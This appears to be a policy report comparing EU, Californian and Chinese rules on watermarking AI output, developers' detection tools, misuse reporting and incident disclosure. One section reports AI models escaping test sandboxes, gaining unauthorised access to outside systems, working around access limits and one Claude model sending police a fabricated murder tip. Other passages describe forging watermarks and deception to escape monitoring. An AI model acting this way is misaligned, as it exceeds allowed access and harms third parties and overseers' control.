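Measure 4.4 requires signatories to provide documentation and access to the marking and detection systems when regulators make a reasoned request. An authority could therefore measure the false positive rate with the developer's real key. It would need the staff and the will to do so, and confidentiality rules would protect the company's trade secrets, possibly including some of the results.

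The Code says almost nothing about a developer's fifth decision, what misuse to report. It allows companies to log their models' output as an extra aid to detection, but states that this creates no general commitment to log or monitor users' requests. The Commission's guidelines also tell companies not to process information about who created a text when they mark or detect it. Both rules protect privacy and leave misuse reporting to other laws and to the developer.

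### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its law before the EU Code existed and has already rewritten it. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), SB 942, created the duties. A 2025 act of the same name, AB 853, postponed them to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and for makers of cameras and phones. Eight weeks after the act took effect, California enacted a third law, SB 1000, which has applied since 30 September 2026.

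SB 942 covered generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It required their developers to attach a hidden disclosure to generated media, offer an optional visible label, and provide a free detection tool. SB 1000 removed the threshold, so the act now covers any generative system that the public can use in California, including those from small companies, with limited exemptions. It also dropped the requirement to offer a visible label. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a developer may now send users to another organisation's verification tool instead of building its own, if that tool meets the law's conditions.

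The duties apply to images, video and audio, but not to text. A company that offers only a text chatbot has nothing to mark, even though the act's definition of a generative system covers the chatbot. In an earlier version of SB 942, the detection tool would have covered text, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) later gave a possible reason for leaving text out, writing in its analysis of SB 1000 that standards for watermarking images and video had made progress, but that how to watermark text was "far less clear". That analysis came two years after SB 942, so lawmakers may have had other reasons at the time.

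In a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the three experts who chaired the EU's working group on marking called the European rules "aligned" with California's. This is broadly true for images, video and audio. For text, the EU requires a watermark but California requires nothing, so OpenAI can leave ChatGPT's text unmarked by default in its home state.

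California's rules for media are in some ways stricter than the EU's. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the hidden disclosure must, where feasible, be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". It must also follow recognised industry standards, so that other organisations' software can read it. The verification tool must be open to the public, and a developer may set reasonable limits on access only to address "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its system or to prevent malicious use. Neither of OpenAI's stated reasons for restricting its text detector is among these grounds, so OpenAI would need a different justification if California extended the act to text on the same terms.

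The penalties are small for a large company. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a new violation, so a breach lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue, so the law is less likely to go unenforced if one of them doesn't act.

The act requires no accuracy test. Developers have to collect user feedback on how well the tool works and use it when they try to improve the tool. Users can report obvious failures, but they rarely know a file's true origin, so their feedback is a poor way to measure error rates.

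California has separately begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one new law sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations and another requires a register of auditors by 2029. These laws may eventually create bodies qualified to test a detector, but the Transparency Act would still have to require developers to use such a body.

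### China's labels and the role of platforms

A sponsored article in the trade publication IP STARS criticizes the EU rule because a hidden mark informs readers only if somebody looks for it, and raises the question of how often people check content with a detection tool. Another part of the EU Act requires visible labels on some published text, but not if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

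China requires visible labels more widely and makes platforms check for hidden ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. Chatbots and writing tools must show users a notice that a machine generated the text, in the text or in the interface around it. If users can download or export the content, the file must include a visible label.

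Developers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the developer's name or code and a reference number for the content. A national standard fixes the format, so reading the label requires no secret key. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can copy a paragraph from a chat window without the notice and publish it unmarked. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but this is hard to enforce when nothing in the text shows it was ever labeled.

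Platforms that distribute content must examine the metadata of uploaded files and tell readers what they find. There are three levels of certainty:

- If the hidden label is present, the platform tells readers that the content is generated.
- If there is no label but the user declares that a machine made the content, the platform says that it may be generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected of being generated.

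The developer is then no longer the only party able to check, and readers don't have to find a detector themselves. However, the third level depends on forensic detection, so a platform may wrongly suspect a person's own writing of being AI-generated. Some platforms also belong to AI developers. ByteDance, for example, runs both the chatbot Doubao and the video platform Douyin, so the same company may attach a label and later decide how to treat it.

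California's duties for large platforms will begin on 1 January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later, according to TechInformed. The EU's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people identify them, although the largest platforms have separate duties to reduce risks such as disinformation. None of these rules would let a platform test for a secret text watermark without the developer's help.

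China's measures also let a developer supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The developer must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and must then keep records of who received the content for at least six months. These records could help the authorities trace misuse, but the measures don't require the developer to search them or publish what it finds. The measures set no fines of their own, and violations are handled under existing laws.

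### Why the drafters left so much open

Drafters in Brussels and Sacramento stress that the technology is immature. Bontcheva and colleagues write that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, and that the field still needs standards for watermarks. The sponsor of SB 1000 told the Assembly committee that some methods could not yet withstand deliberate attacks or ordinary changes to a file. A law that prescribed one method might lock in a poor one, so the Code lets developers switch to a new technique if they can prove that it works at least as well.

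Critics such as Aaronson, who regretted the lack of public detection tools, still object to the result. Immature technology is a good reason not to require a high detection rate, but it doesn't justify keeping the actual rate private. Signatories already have to measure their error rates, so the Code could have required them to publish those rates without setting a minimum standard.

The lack of benchmarks is a better defense of the drafters, because figures from each company's own tests would not be comparable. A public test set could help, but developers might tune their systems to it. An authority could avoid both problems by running its own unpublished test on each detector. The Code allows for this but doesn't require it.

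Cost is the other main reason. Bontcheva and colleagues want simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, and the Commission accepts that some measures may cost more than they are worth. But it doesn't accept a company's own lack of skill as an excuse, because it judges technical feasibility by what the available technology can do, regardless of the company's resources.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, supported removing the million-user threshold because it wanted every developer to be responsible for hidden disclosures. A small company may find this easier if it can use a free standard and somebody else's tool. Text watermarks are harder to add this way because the company needs access to the step that selects each word. If it rents a model through an API, only the model's developer can provide that access.

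The Code lets even the largest developers test their own detectors, and concern for small companies can't explain why. The Code already gives companies with fewer than a million monthly users more freedom to charge for detection, and its drafters could have used the same threshold to require outside testing from larger companies.

### What each law changes

The table shows how each of the three regimes affects the five decisions. "Removed" means the developer no longer has a lawful choice, "reduced" means it has less room to favour its own interests, and "remains" means the law leaves the decision largely to the developer.

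| Decision | EU: Article 50(2) and the Code | California: SB 942 as amended | China: 2025 labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to mark | **Removed** for most text over 200 tokens and for other media; code and translations are exempt | **Removed** for images, video and audio; **remains** for text | **Reduced** for text, which needs a visible notice but no watermark; **removed** for hidden labels in files |
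| How strong the mark is | **Reduced**: it must be robust where feasible, but there is no minimum detection rate | **Reduced** for media, which need a mark that is very hard to remove where feasible; **remains** for text | **Remains**: watermarks are optional, and metadata is easy to delete |
| Who may check | **Reduced**: detectors are free, but developers may limit text detection to verified experts | **Reduced** for media through a free public tool; **remains** for text | **Reduced**: platforms must read hidden labels, which need no secret key |
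| Who measures accuracy | **Reduced**: developers use their own tests, but regulators can demand access | **Remains**: developers need only collect user feedback | **Remains**: developers need not publish error rates |
| What misuse to report | **Remains** | **Remains** | **Remains**, although developers must keep some records for six months |

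## What developers have marked, and who may check it

In July 2025, about a year before the EU's marking duty began, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published a table showing how seven developers marked their models' output. Google was the only one with a text watermark in use. OpenAI had one but had not released it, and the Institute found none at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu. By December 2026, Anthropic was marking Claude's text worldwide, and OpenAI had announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the EU.

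Image marking was more common in 2025. Google put an invisible watermark in images, OpenAI attached signed metadata, and Meta used invisible marks that its own detector and partner platforms could read.

A developer listed as "None found" may still have had a watermark, since a company that secretly marked its text to catch distillers would have had the same entry. Google's entry may instead overstate what could be detected. It lists the text watermark as detectable with an online tool that had limited access, but when Google launched that tool in May 2025, it promised text detection only "in the coming weeks", in a footnote to the launch post, *SynthID Detector*.

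| Developer | Text watermark, July 2025 | Text watermark, December 2026 | Can users switch it off? | Who may test text | Who may test media or files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In use | In use in Gemini | No known way | No public tool | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Anthropic | None found | Worldwide, on 19 models | No known switch, but some settings can weaken it on six older models | Eligible organisations | Anyone (metadata in files) |
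| OpenAI | Developed, not released | Announced for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional in the API | API customers choose | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone (images and audio) |
| Meta | None found | Has published a method; use in products unclear | Unclear | No known tool | Meta and partner platforms, as of July 2025 |
| Microsoft | Not in the table | Unclear for its own models | Unclear | No known tool | Unclear |
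| xAI | None found | None known | Not applicable | No known tool | No known tool |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu | None found | None known | Whoever runs the downloaded model decides | No known tool | Platforms, for the metadata that Chinese law requires |

### Google's watermark and its public portal

Google launched SynthID in August 2023 as a trial for some business customers of its image generator. It extended the system to text and video in May 2024 and published the code for the text version that October, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining SynthID* (2026). By May 2026, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, up from about 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier.

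Those totals imply that Google was marking about 250 million files a day. Google says people now make a million requests a day to check files for a hidden mark, or roughly one for every 250 newly marked files. Some of those requests are for unmarked files.

Gemini's text watermark caused almost no controversy. Claude's uses a version of the same method, but users cancelled over it and tools to remove it spread on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bergmann (2026) draws this contrast in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon*, an article for IBM. IBM has signed the EU Code and has an interest in calming people down, but if marking alone drove users away, Gemini's users should have reacted similarly. Many of them probably never heard about the watermark, and those who did had little reason to expect that a teacher or client could test for it. Anthropic, by contrast, announced its watermark and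 a plan for detection within days of each other.

Google at first restricted its detector for media too. Its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* limited access to working journalists and verification professionals who applied from a corporate email address. In early October 2026 the company opened the portal to everyone. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists the 20 file formats the portal accepts: 11 for images, three for video and six for audio. The public portal still did not accept text 17 months after Google had promised text detection within weeks.

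It is unclear who outside Google can test a passage for Gemini's watermark. Google signed the EU Code in July 2026 (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), so it must give regulators, journalists and researchers access even if the public has none.

The portal is also poorly suited to measuring its own accuracy. Google publishes no error rates there, limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. To be reasonably confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one file in 1,000, a tester would need to check about 3,000 unmarked files with no false alarms. At an illustrative limit of 20 uploads a day, that would take five months.

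### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic explained Claude's text watermark on 14 August 2026, twelve days after the EU duty began. The company said it was making the change "to comply with the EU AI Act". It didn't say it would have introduced the watermark anyway.

Anthropic added the watermark to Claude's models in stages. Models launched on or after 2 August had to carry it from the start, and in mid-September Bergmann named two that did, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. By early December, Anthropic listed 19 watermarked models, including some released long before the law applied. The watermark covers Claude's apps, its programming tool Claude Code, the API, and Claude sold through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

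Anthropic describes no switch for turning the watermark off. However, on six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks words other than the most likely one. At the lowest temperature, the model always picks the most likely word, so the watermark key cannot affect the choice. A business that knows this could avoid most of the watermark without editing anything, but it would have to use an older model and accept less varied text.

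Anthropic marks text worldwide, although EU law didn't require it to do so outside the EU. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* calls this a choice and suggests that one system was cheaper to build than two. That fits Anthropic's explanation that it lacked a durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI has since shown that a developer can vary the default by region in its own apps. Doing so is harder in an API, where the developer may not know where its customer's readers live, and OpenAI leaves that decision to the customer. Anthropic may yet vary its marking by region too. It wrote that it was marking text globally "at launch" and would keep evaluating other approaches, so people outside the EU can't count on the watermark staying.

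Anyone can use the free Claude Content Checker to look for Anthropic's signed metadata in a file. To test text, an organisation has to fill in a request form. Anthropic accepts nearly the same groups that the EU Code names, from regulators to educational organisations. It also accepts some businesses with their own legal marking duties, but not a person whose employer accuses them of using Claude.

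According to PPC Land, the Code entitles the groups it names to free access with no volume limit. Approved researchers may therefore be able to run much larger tests on Claude's text than the public can on Google's images. Dao and colleagues did not have such access when they tested OpenAI's method. However, Anthropic decides who qualifies, and it is unclear how many organisations it has admitted.

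### OpenAI's checker and Google's growing role

OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to images in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and previewed a public page where anyone could check an image for either signal. In July it extended the watermark and the checker to audio. It also gave businesses an API for running checks in their own products and let them apply for higher usage limits.

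If the tool finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion about the file. The company's help page lists ordinary reasons why one of its own images might show no signal, such as an unsupported product, a lost metadata field or heavy compression. The public therefore learns almost nothing from a negative result, although a positive one is useful.

OpenAI's checker recognises only OpenAI's marks, just as the Gemini app recognises only Google's. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google's portal can find SynthID watermarks in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. OpenAI therefore no longer has sole control over whether people can check its pictures. If it closed its checker, people could still use Google's for as long as the two companies kept cooperating.

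An outside check is better than a developer checking only itself, but Google, the outside checker, is a direct competitor that designed the watermark and sets the terms. Google gains if people come to trust SynthID and may gain little from publishing its failures. Users also have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons asked Google for an alternative and didn't get one.

None of this extends to text, where Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each still hold their own key.

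### Developers with no known text watermark

Meta and Microsoft have both signed the EU Code, which commits them to marking text, but signing isn't evidence that they have started. InfoQ (2026) described Meta's marking in August only for synthetic media, to which Meta attaches C2PA metadata. Meta has the technology to mark text, since its researchers have published TextSeal and tested it against rivals' methods. Microsoft sells Claude models with marked output through its cloud, but we can't infer from this whether it marks the output of its own models.

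xAI doesn't appear to have signed, and no text watermark in Grok is publicly known. It still has to comply with Article 50(2) if it offers Grok in the EU, so either it has a method it hasn't described or it is relying on regulators to be slow.

China's labelling measures took effect after the July 2025 table, but they don't require DeepSeek or Zhipu to watermark text. Both companies also publish the weights of models, which anyone can run on their own computers. The person who runs the model controls the software that selects each word. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes a version of SynthID-Text in which the watermark is an extra component in that software, and the person can leave it out. The same applies to Google's downloadable Gemma models, even though Google marks Gemini. If a law required the operators of every large chatbot to watermark text, people could therefore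 still produce unmarked text with models that are somewhat behind the best but good enough for a school essay.

### Why the public can check a picture but not a paragraph

In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI wrote that its teams had prioritized images and audio over text because people widely considered them riskier. This was the company's earliest explanation for working on media first, and it concerned neither accuracy nor revenue. Starting with the riskier formats was sensible, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI kept its text detector closed after building it.

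Accuracy is the more relevant defence, and Google's image detector did much better in tests than OpenAI's text detector. Google tested SynthID-O, the version of its image watermark for partners, against 30 kinds of alteration. Across all the worst-case alterations, the detector found 99.72% of marks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to Rijo. In the hardest category, which combined alterations at full strength, it still found 98.06%. OpenAI's text detector, with a looser limit on false positives, found 17% after heavy word replacement. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although Google's figures come from its own tests and may not hold for the public portal.

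Missed marks can't be the whole reason, though, because the public file checkers miss them too, and OpenAI's checker draws no conclusion when it finds no signal. False positives are a better reason, because a text watermark can produce them and signed metadata almost never does.

But a developer can reduce false positives by accepting only long passages and setting a strict threshold. Suppose OpenAI offered a public tool for texts of at least 1,000 words that wrongly flagged one human text in 100,000. Extrapolating from OpenAI's figures for psychology passages suggests that the tool would still detect well over 99% of unedited texts from OpenAI's models. It would miss nearly all heavily edited texts, and OpenAI would first have to show that its real watermark key achieved that false-positive rate. Still, the tool would produce few false accusations and would catch students who paste in answers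 unchanged, the sort of customers a developer might lose.

Google marked text without a legal duty and probably has less to lose than OpenAI, yet it too has opened its media detector but not its text detector. This seems to favour the accuracy explanation, but Google has never had to find out what its users would do if others could test their text. It may be keeping the text detector closed partly to preserve the calm that Bergmann describes.

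The remaining explanation for keeping a detector closed is security. An open detector would help some people remove the watermark, as Li of OpenAI argued, but keeping it closed doesn't stop every attack. United Nations University cites work at ETH Zurich in which attackers spent less than $50 querying a watermarked model's API and learned enough to forge its watermark on human writing more than 80% of the time. It is unclear whether this would work on Claude or ChatGPT.

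Concern about accuracy explains fairly well why developers are more careful with text than with pictures. It explains much less convincingly why they offer the public no text tool at all. Commercial interest and fear that people would remove the watermark both fit that decision. If a developer published error rates for the key it actually uses, an outsider could begin to separate concern about accuracy from these other motives. If the rates were good and the detector stayed closed, accuracy would explain little of the decision to withhold it.

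### How much of the change the EU duty explains

The period from July 2025 to December 2026 is a rough natural experiment, because a law changed and the same companies can be compared before and after. Of the seven developers in the Institute's table, one marked text in July 2025 and three do in December 2026, if OpenAI's European rollout has gone as announced. The two that began marking text in that period both gave the law as their reason.

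The lack of a usable method can't have held back Anthropic or OpenAI for most of that time. OpenAI had had a working watermark since about 2023. Google published SynthID-Text and its code in October 2024, and Anthropic adopted the method only 22 months later, within two weeks of the duty taking effect. Watermarks did improve in those years, and textGrain was new in 2026, so better technology may have made the decision easier.

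OpenAI's defaults provide the best evidence, because the company announced them on the same day for the same watermark. It turned the watermark on by default for people in the EU and left it off for everyone else. Bergmann had predicted three weeks earlier that most providers would probably follow Anthropic and mark worldwide, but OpenAI, the largest chatbot developer, limited its default to roughly where the law applied.

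The comparison supports only limited conclusions. It includes only seven companies, and their decisions depend on one another, since OpenAI risked losing fewer users once Anthropic had acted. The law covers every developer that sells in the EU, so there is no control group. July 2025 is also an imperfect baseline. The AI Act had passed in 2024, so a developer might have postponed a watermark until it knew what the rules would require, which would make the law's effect look larger than it was. The comparison is weaker still for images and audio, because California's duties began on the same day as the EU's.

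The evidence for the later date also consists largely of announcements, which people without access to a detector can't check.

In July 2025 the public could not test a passage for a major chatbot's watermark, and that was still true in December 2026. The EU Code requires public detectors for media the public may see but lets developers restrict detectors for free-form text, and the companies' policies make the same distinction. The Code may reflect what developers were already willing to make public, rather than having determined it. Its drafters had consulted the industry, and OpenAI previewed its public image checker in May 2026, a month before the final Code appeared.

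## Developers' reports of misuse compared with what outsiders found

A developer's logs are much better evidence of misuse than a watermark, because they record what users asked for, including the rewordings they tried after the model refused. Outsiders see only evidence such as published posts and images, victims' complaints, and the answers a model gives to test accounts. A test account can show that a model will produce something harmful, but not how often real users ask for it.

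OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which outsiders could see only part of the misuse. Anyone on social media could have come across the invented American and Chinese immigrant personas who encouraged an influencer's criticism of the United States. Only OpenAI could see that the people behind the personas had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and had used it to polish internal work reports that revealed their security precautions.

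### What threat reports leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish threat reports on selected cases of misuse. The reports typically describe who the users seem to have been, what they wanted from the model, and how the developer responded, usually by banning the accounts and sharing evidence with the authorities or other companies. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse.

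Security teams can use developers' misuse reports to recognise the same methods elsewhere, but the reports are poor evidence of how much misuse there is, because the developer picks the cases and readers can't see the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that only one case in Anthropic's September report, involving distillation, concerned its powerful Fable or Mythos models. Those models may be better protected, but the same pattern would appear if Anthropic were worse at spotting misuse of them.

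A count of banned accounts has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many offenders the developer missed. A developer that bans 1,000 accounts may have caught 90% of about 1,100 offenders or 10% of 10,000. If it bans 2,000 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at finding it.

Outside evidence could help separate these explanations. Suppose banks and social networks find 50 scam rings that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's records show that it had already banned 10 of them. That would mean OpenAI catches about a fifth of such rings, so if it had banned 100 in all, there would be about 500. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both searches mostly find the clumsiest scammers, or if the searchers share leads, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low.

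Developers and outsiders share leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. This cooperation catches more offenders, but it also suggests that a developer's logs aren't always enough to reveal misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models, so even a diligent developer can see only part of an operation.

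Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on Gemini. Mandiant investigates break-ins from the victim's side, so it may find traces of AI use even if the attacker never used Gemini. Google still decides which of those cases to publish.

### Counting Grok's images from outside

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered images from its public account on X, which xAI owns, so outsiders could count them.

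The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. The newspaper ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to classify them as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

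The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok made over an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH extrapolated from the sample to all 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,338 of children.

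With a sample that large, chance would typically shift the estimate of 3 million by no more than about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is less certain because each of the 101 images stands for about 231 others. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The classifier's mistakes could affect the estimate more than chance does. A news article, *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), gives the classifier's F1 score as 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that were flagged. If those shares were 92% and 98%, the score would still be 95%, but the estimate would be about 180,000 images too high.

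CCDH's definition also included people in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. The 3 million may therefore include pictures of invented people and of users who asked for altered pictures of themselves.

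Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied a narrower question over a later period. They used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and looked for conversations in which Grok complied with a user's request to sexualise a real person. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations it could analyse, and human annotation reduced that to about 1,500, or 3% of those analysed. The model could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed because they were abusive. If X removed all of them for that reason, the share would be nearly 6%.

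| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of adults or children, including in swimwear | 65% of images, or 3 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images of real people, made at a user's request | About 3% of conversations with a generated image |

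The fall from 65% to 3% overstates the improvement because the later study used a much narrower definition. X also restricted the feature between the two studies. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it said it would no longer let people prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. X acted before either estimate came out on 22 January, but after a public outcry and while several governments were investigating. Neither X nor xAI responded to the newspaper's requests for comment. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

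xAI could have produced a better count than any of the outsiders. It held the requests and the original photographs, including those from private use, although even its records might not show whether the person in a photo had agreed. Conger and colleagues point out that the January restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Nobody outside the company can sample those. A developer that moves image generation from a public thread to a private app makes discovery less likely, whether or not there is less abuse.

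Victims' complaints are a poor substitute for a sample because some victims never learn that an image exists, and others may see no point in complaining. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which X removed none of the reported non-consensual sexual content within three weeks but acted quickly on copyright complaints. Outside researchers also face legal risk. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data about hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

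### Anthropic's late disclosure

A developer can also be the only one with evidence of what its models themselves have done. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

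Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. The company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

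A wider review found milder cases, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around fees and access limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

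In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while generating and carrying out example tasks on random webpages. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

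Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about Claude's false tip. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company called. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting, a firm with so little chance of being discovered has almost no reason to come forward. Anthropic may have valued a reputation for openness, or felt that it owed the police an explanation. The case is good evidence that developers sometimes disclose embarrassing facts that outsiders would not have found, but it can't show how often they do, because outsiders can't count the cases that developers keep to themselves.

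Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs in which Claude behaved this way. Anthropic had not finished its review, so any totals would have been provisional. But without these figures, readers can't tell whether Claude behaved this way once in 100 runs or once in a million.

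### The American duty to report child abuse material

US law requires online services to report one kind of misuse, apparent child sexual abuse material, when they learn of it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes them to the police. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. But under the same provision, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, companies don't have to monitor their users or search for the material.

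The reason for this limit is constitutional. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and if the law forced companies to search, a court might treat them as agents of the government. Defendants could then try to exclude the evidence. Prosecutors largely avoid this problem when companies search voluntarily.

The number of reports a company files depends heavily on how hard it looks. In 2023, NCMEC received about 30 million reports from Meta's services, nearly 1.5 million from Google and 267 from Apple. Apple's customers store enormous numbers of photos, so the most likely explanation is that Apple searched far less. In 2022, it had dropped a plan to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage. Meta may also have made by far the greatest effort to find abuse, so its count doesn't show that it had by far the worst problem.

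AI developers' counts are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. More users, more image uploads and better screening could each explain part of the rise. Most of the AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025 came from Amazon's scans of data it was collecting to train models, so they provide very little information about how people misuse chatbots.

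A duty to report only what a company finds gives it a reason to look less. A company that searches thoroughly has to send more reports, answer more questions from the police and explain the large number of reports to the press. Many companies search anyway, because they don't want the material on their services.

Outsiders can partly check developers' reports. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, assesses every report, web address, image and video it handles against the legal definition of criminal material, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. The IWF can count images that reach the web, but not those a user generates in a private chat and keeps. Researchers generally can't fill that gap with test accounts, because making such images is a crime.

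### Incident reports under Californian and EU law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either hurts someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

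Neither the Grok images nor the false murder tip appears to meet this definition. The images harmed many people, but not in the ways the law lists. The tip injured nobody, and it deceived a police website, not Anthropic. Even if the law had covered the tip, Anthropic would have met the deadline of 15 days after discovery, because it told the police after nine days.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category might cover millions of sexualised images if a covered model produced them, but the false tip probably would not count as a serious incident.

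A separate code of practice for these models, also voluntary, gives developers between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. That period also starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. But the code goes further than the American child-abuse law because it refers developers to outside evidence, such as police and media reports, and calls for them to make it easier for users and others to report incidents.

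Under both regimes, most of the information goes to officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Officials will be able to compare a developer's reports with complaints from elsewhere, but journalists and researchers mostly won't.

### Users' privacy and help for offenders

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Their logs contain medical questions, business plans and drafts of private letters. A company that searches harder for fraud also examines more of this private material, even if software does most of the reading. A detailed account of how the company caught one offender can help others avoid detection. Anthropic left the names of the organisations out of its October report, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems and partly at their request.

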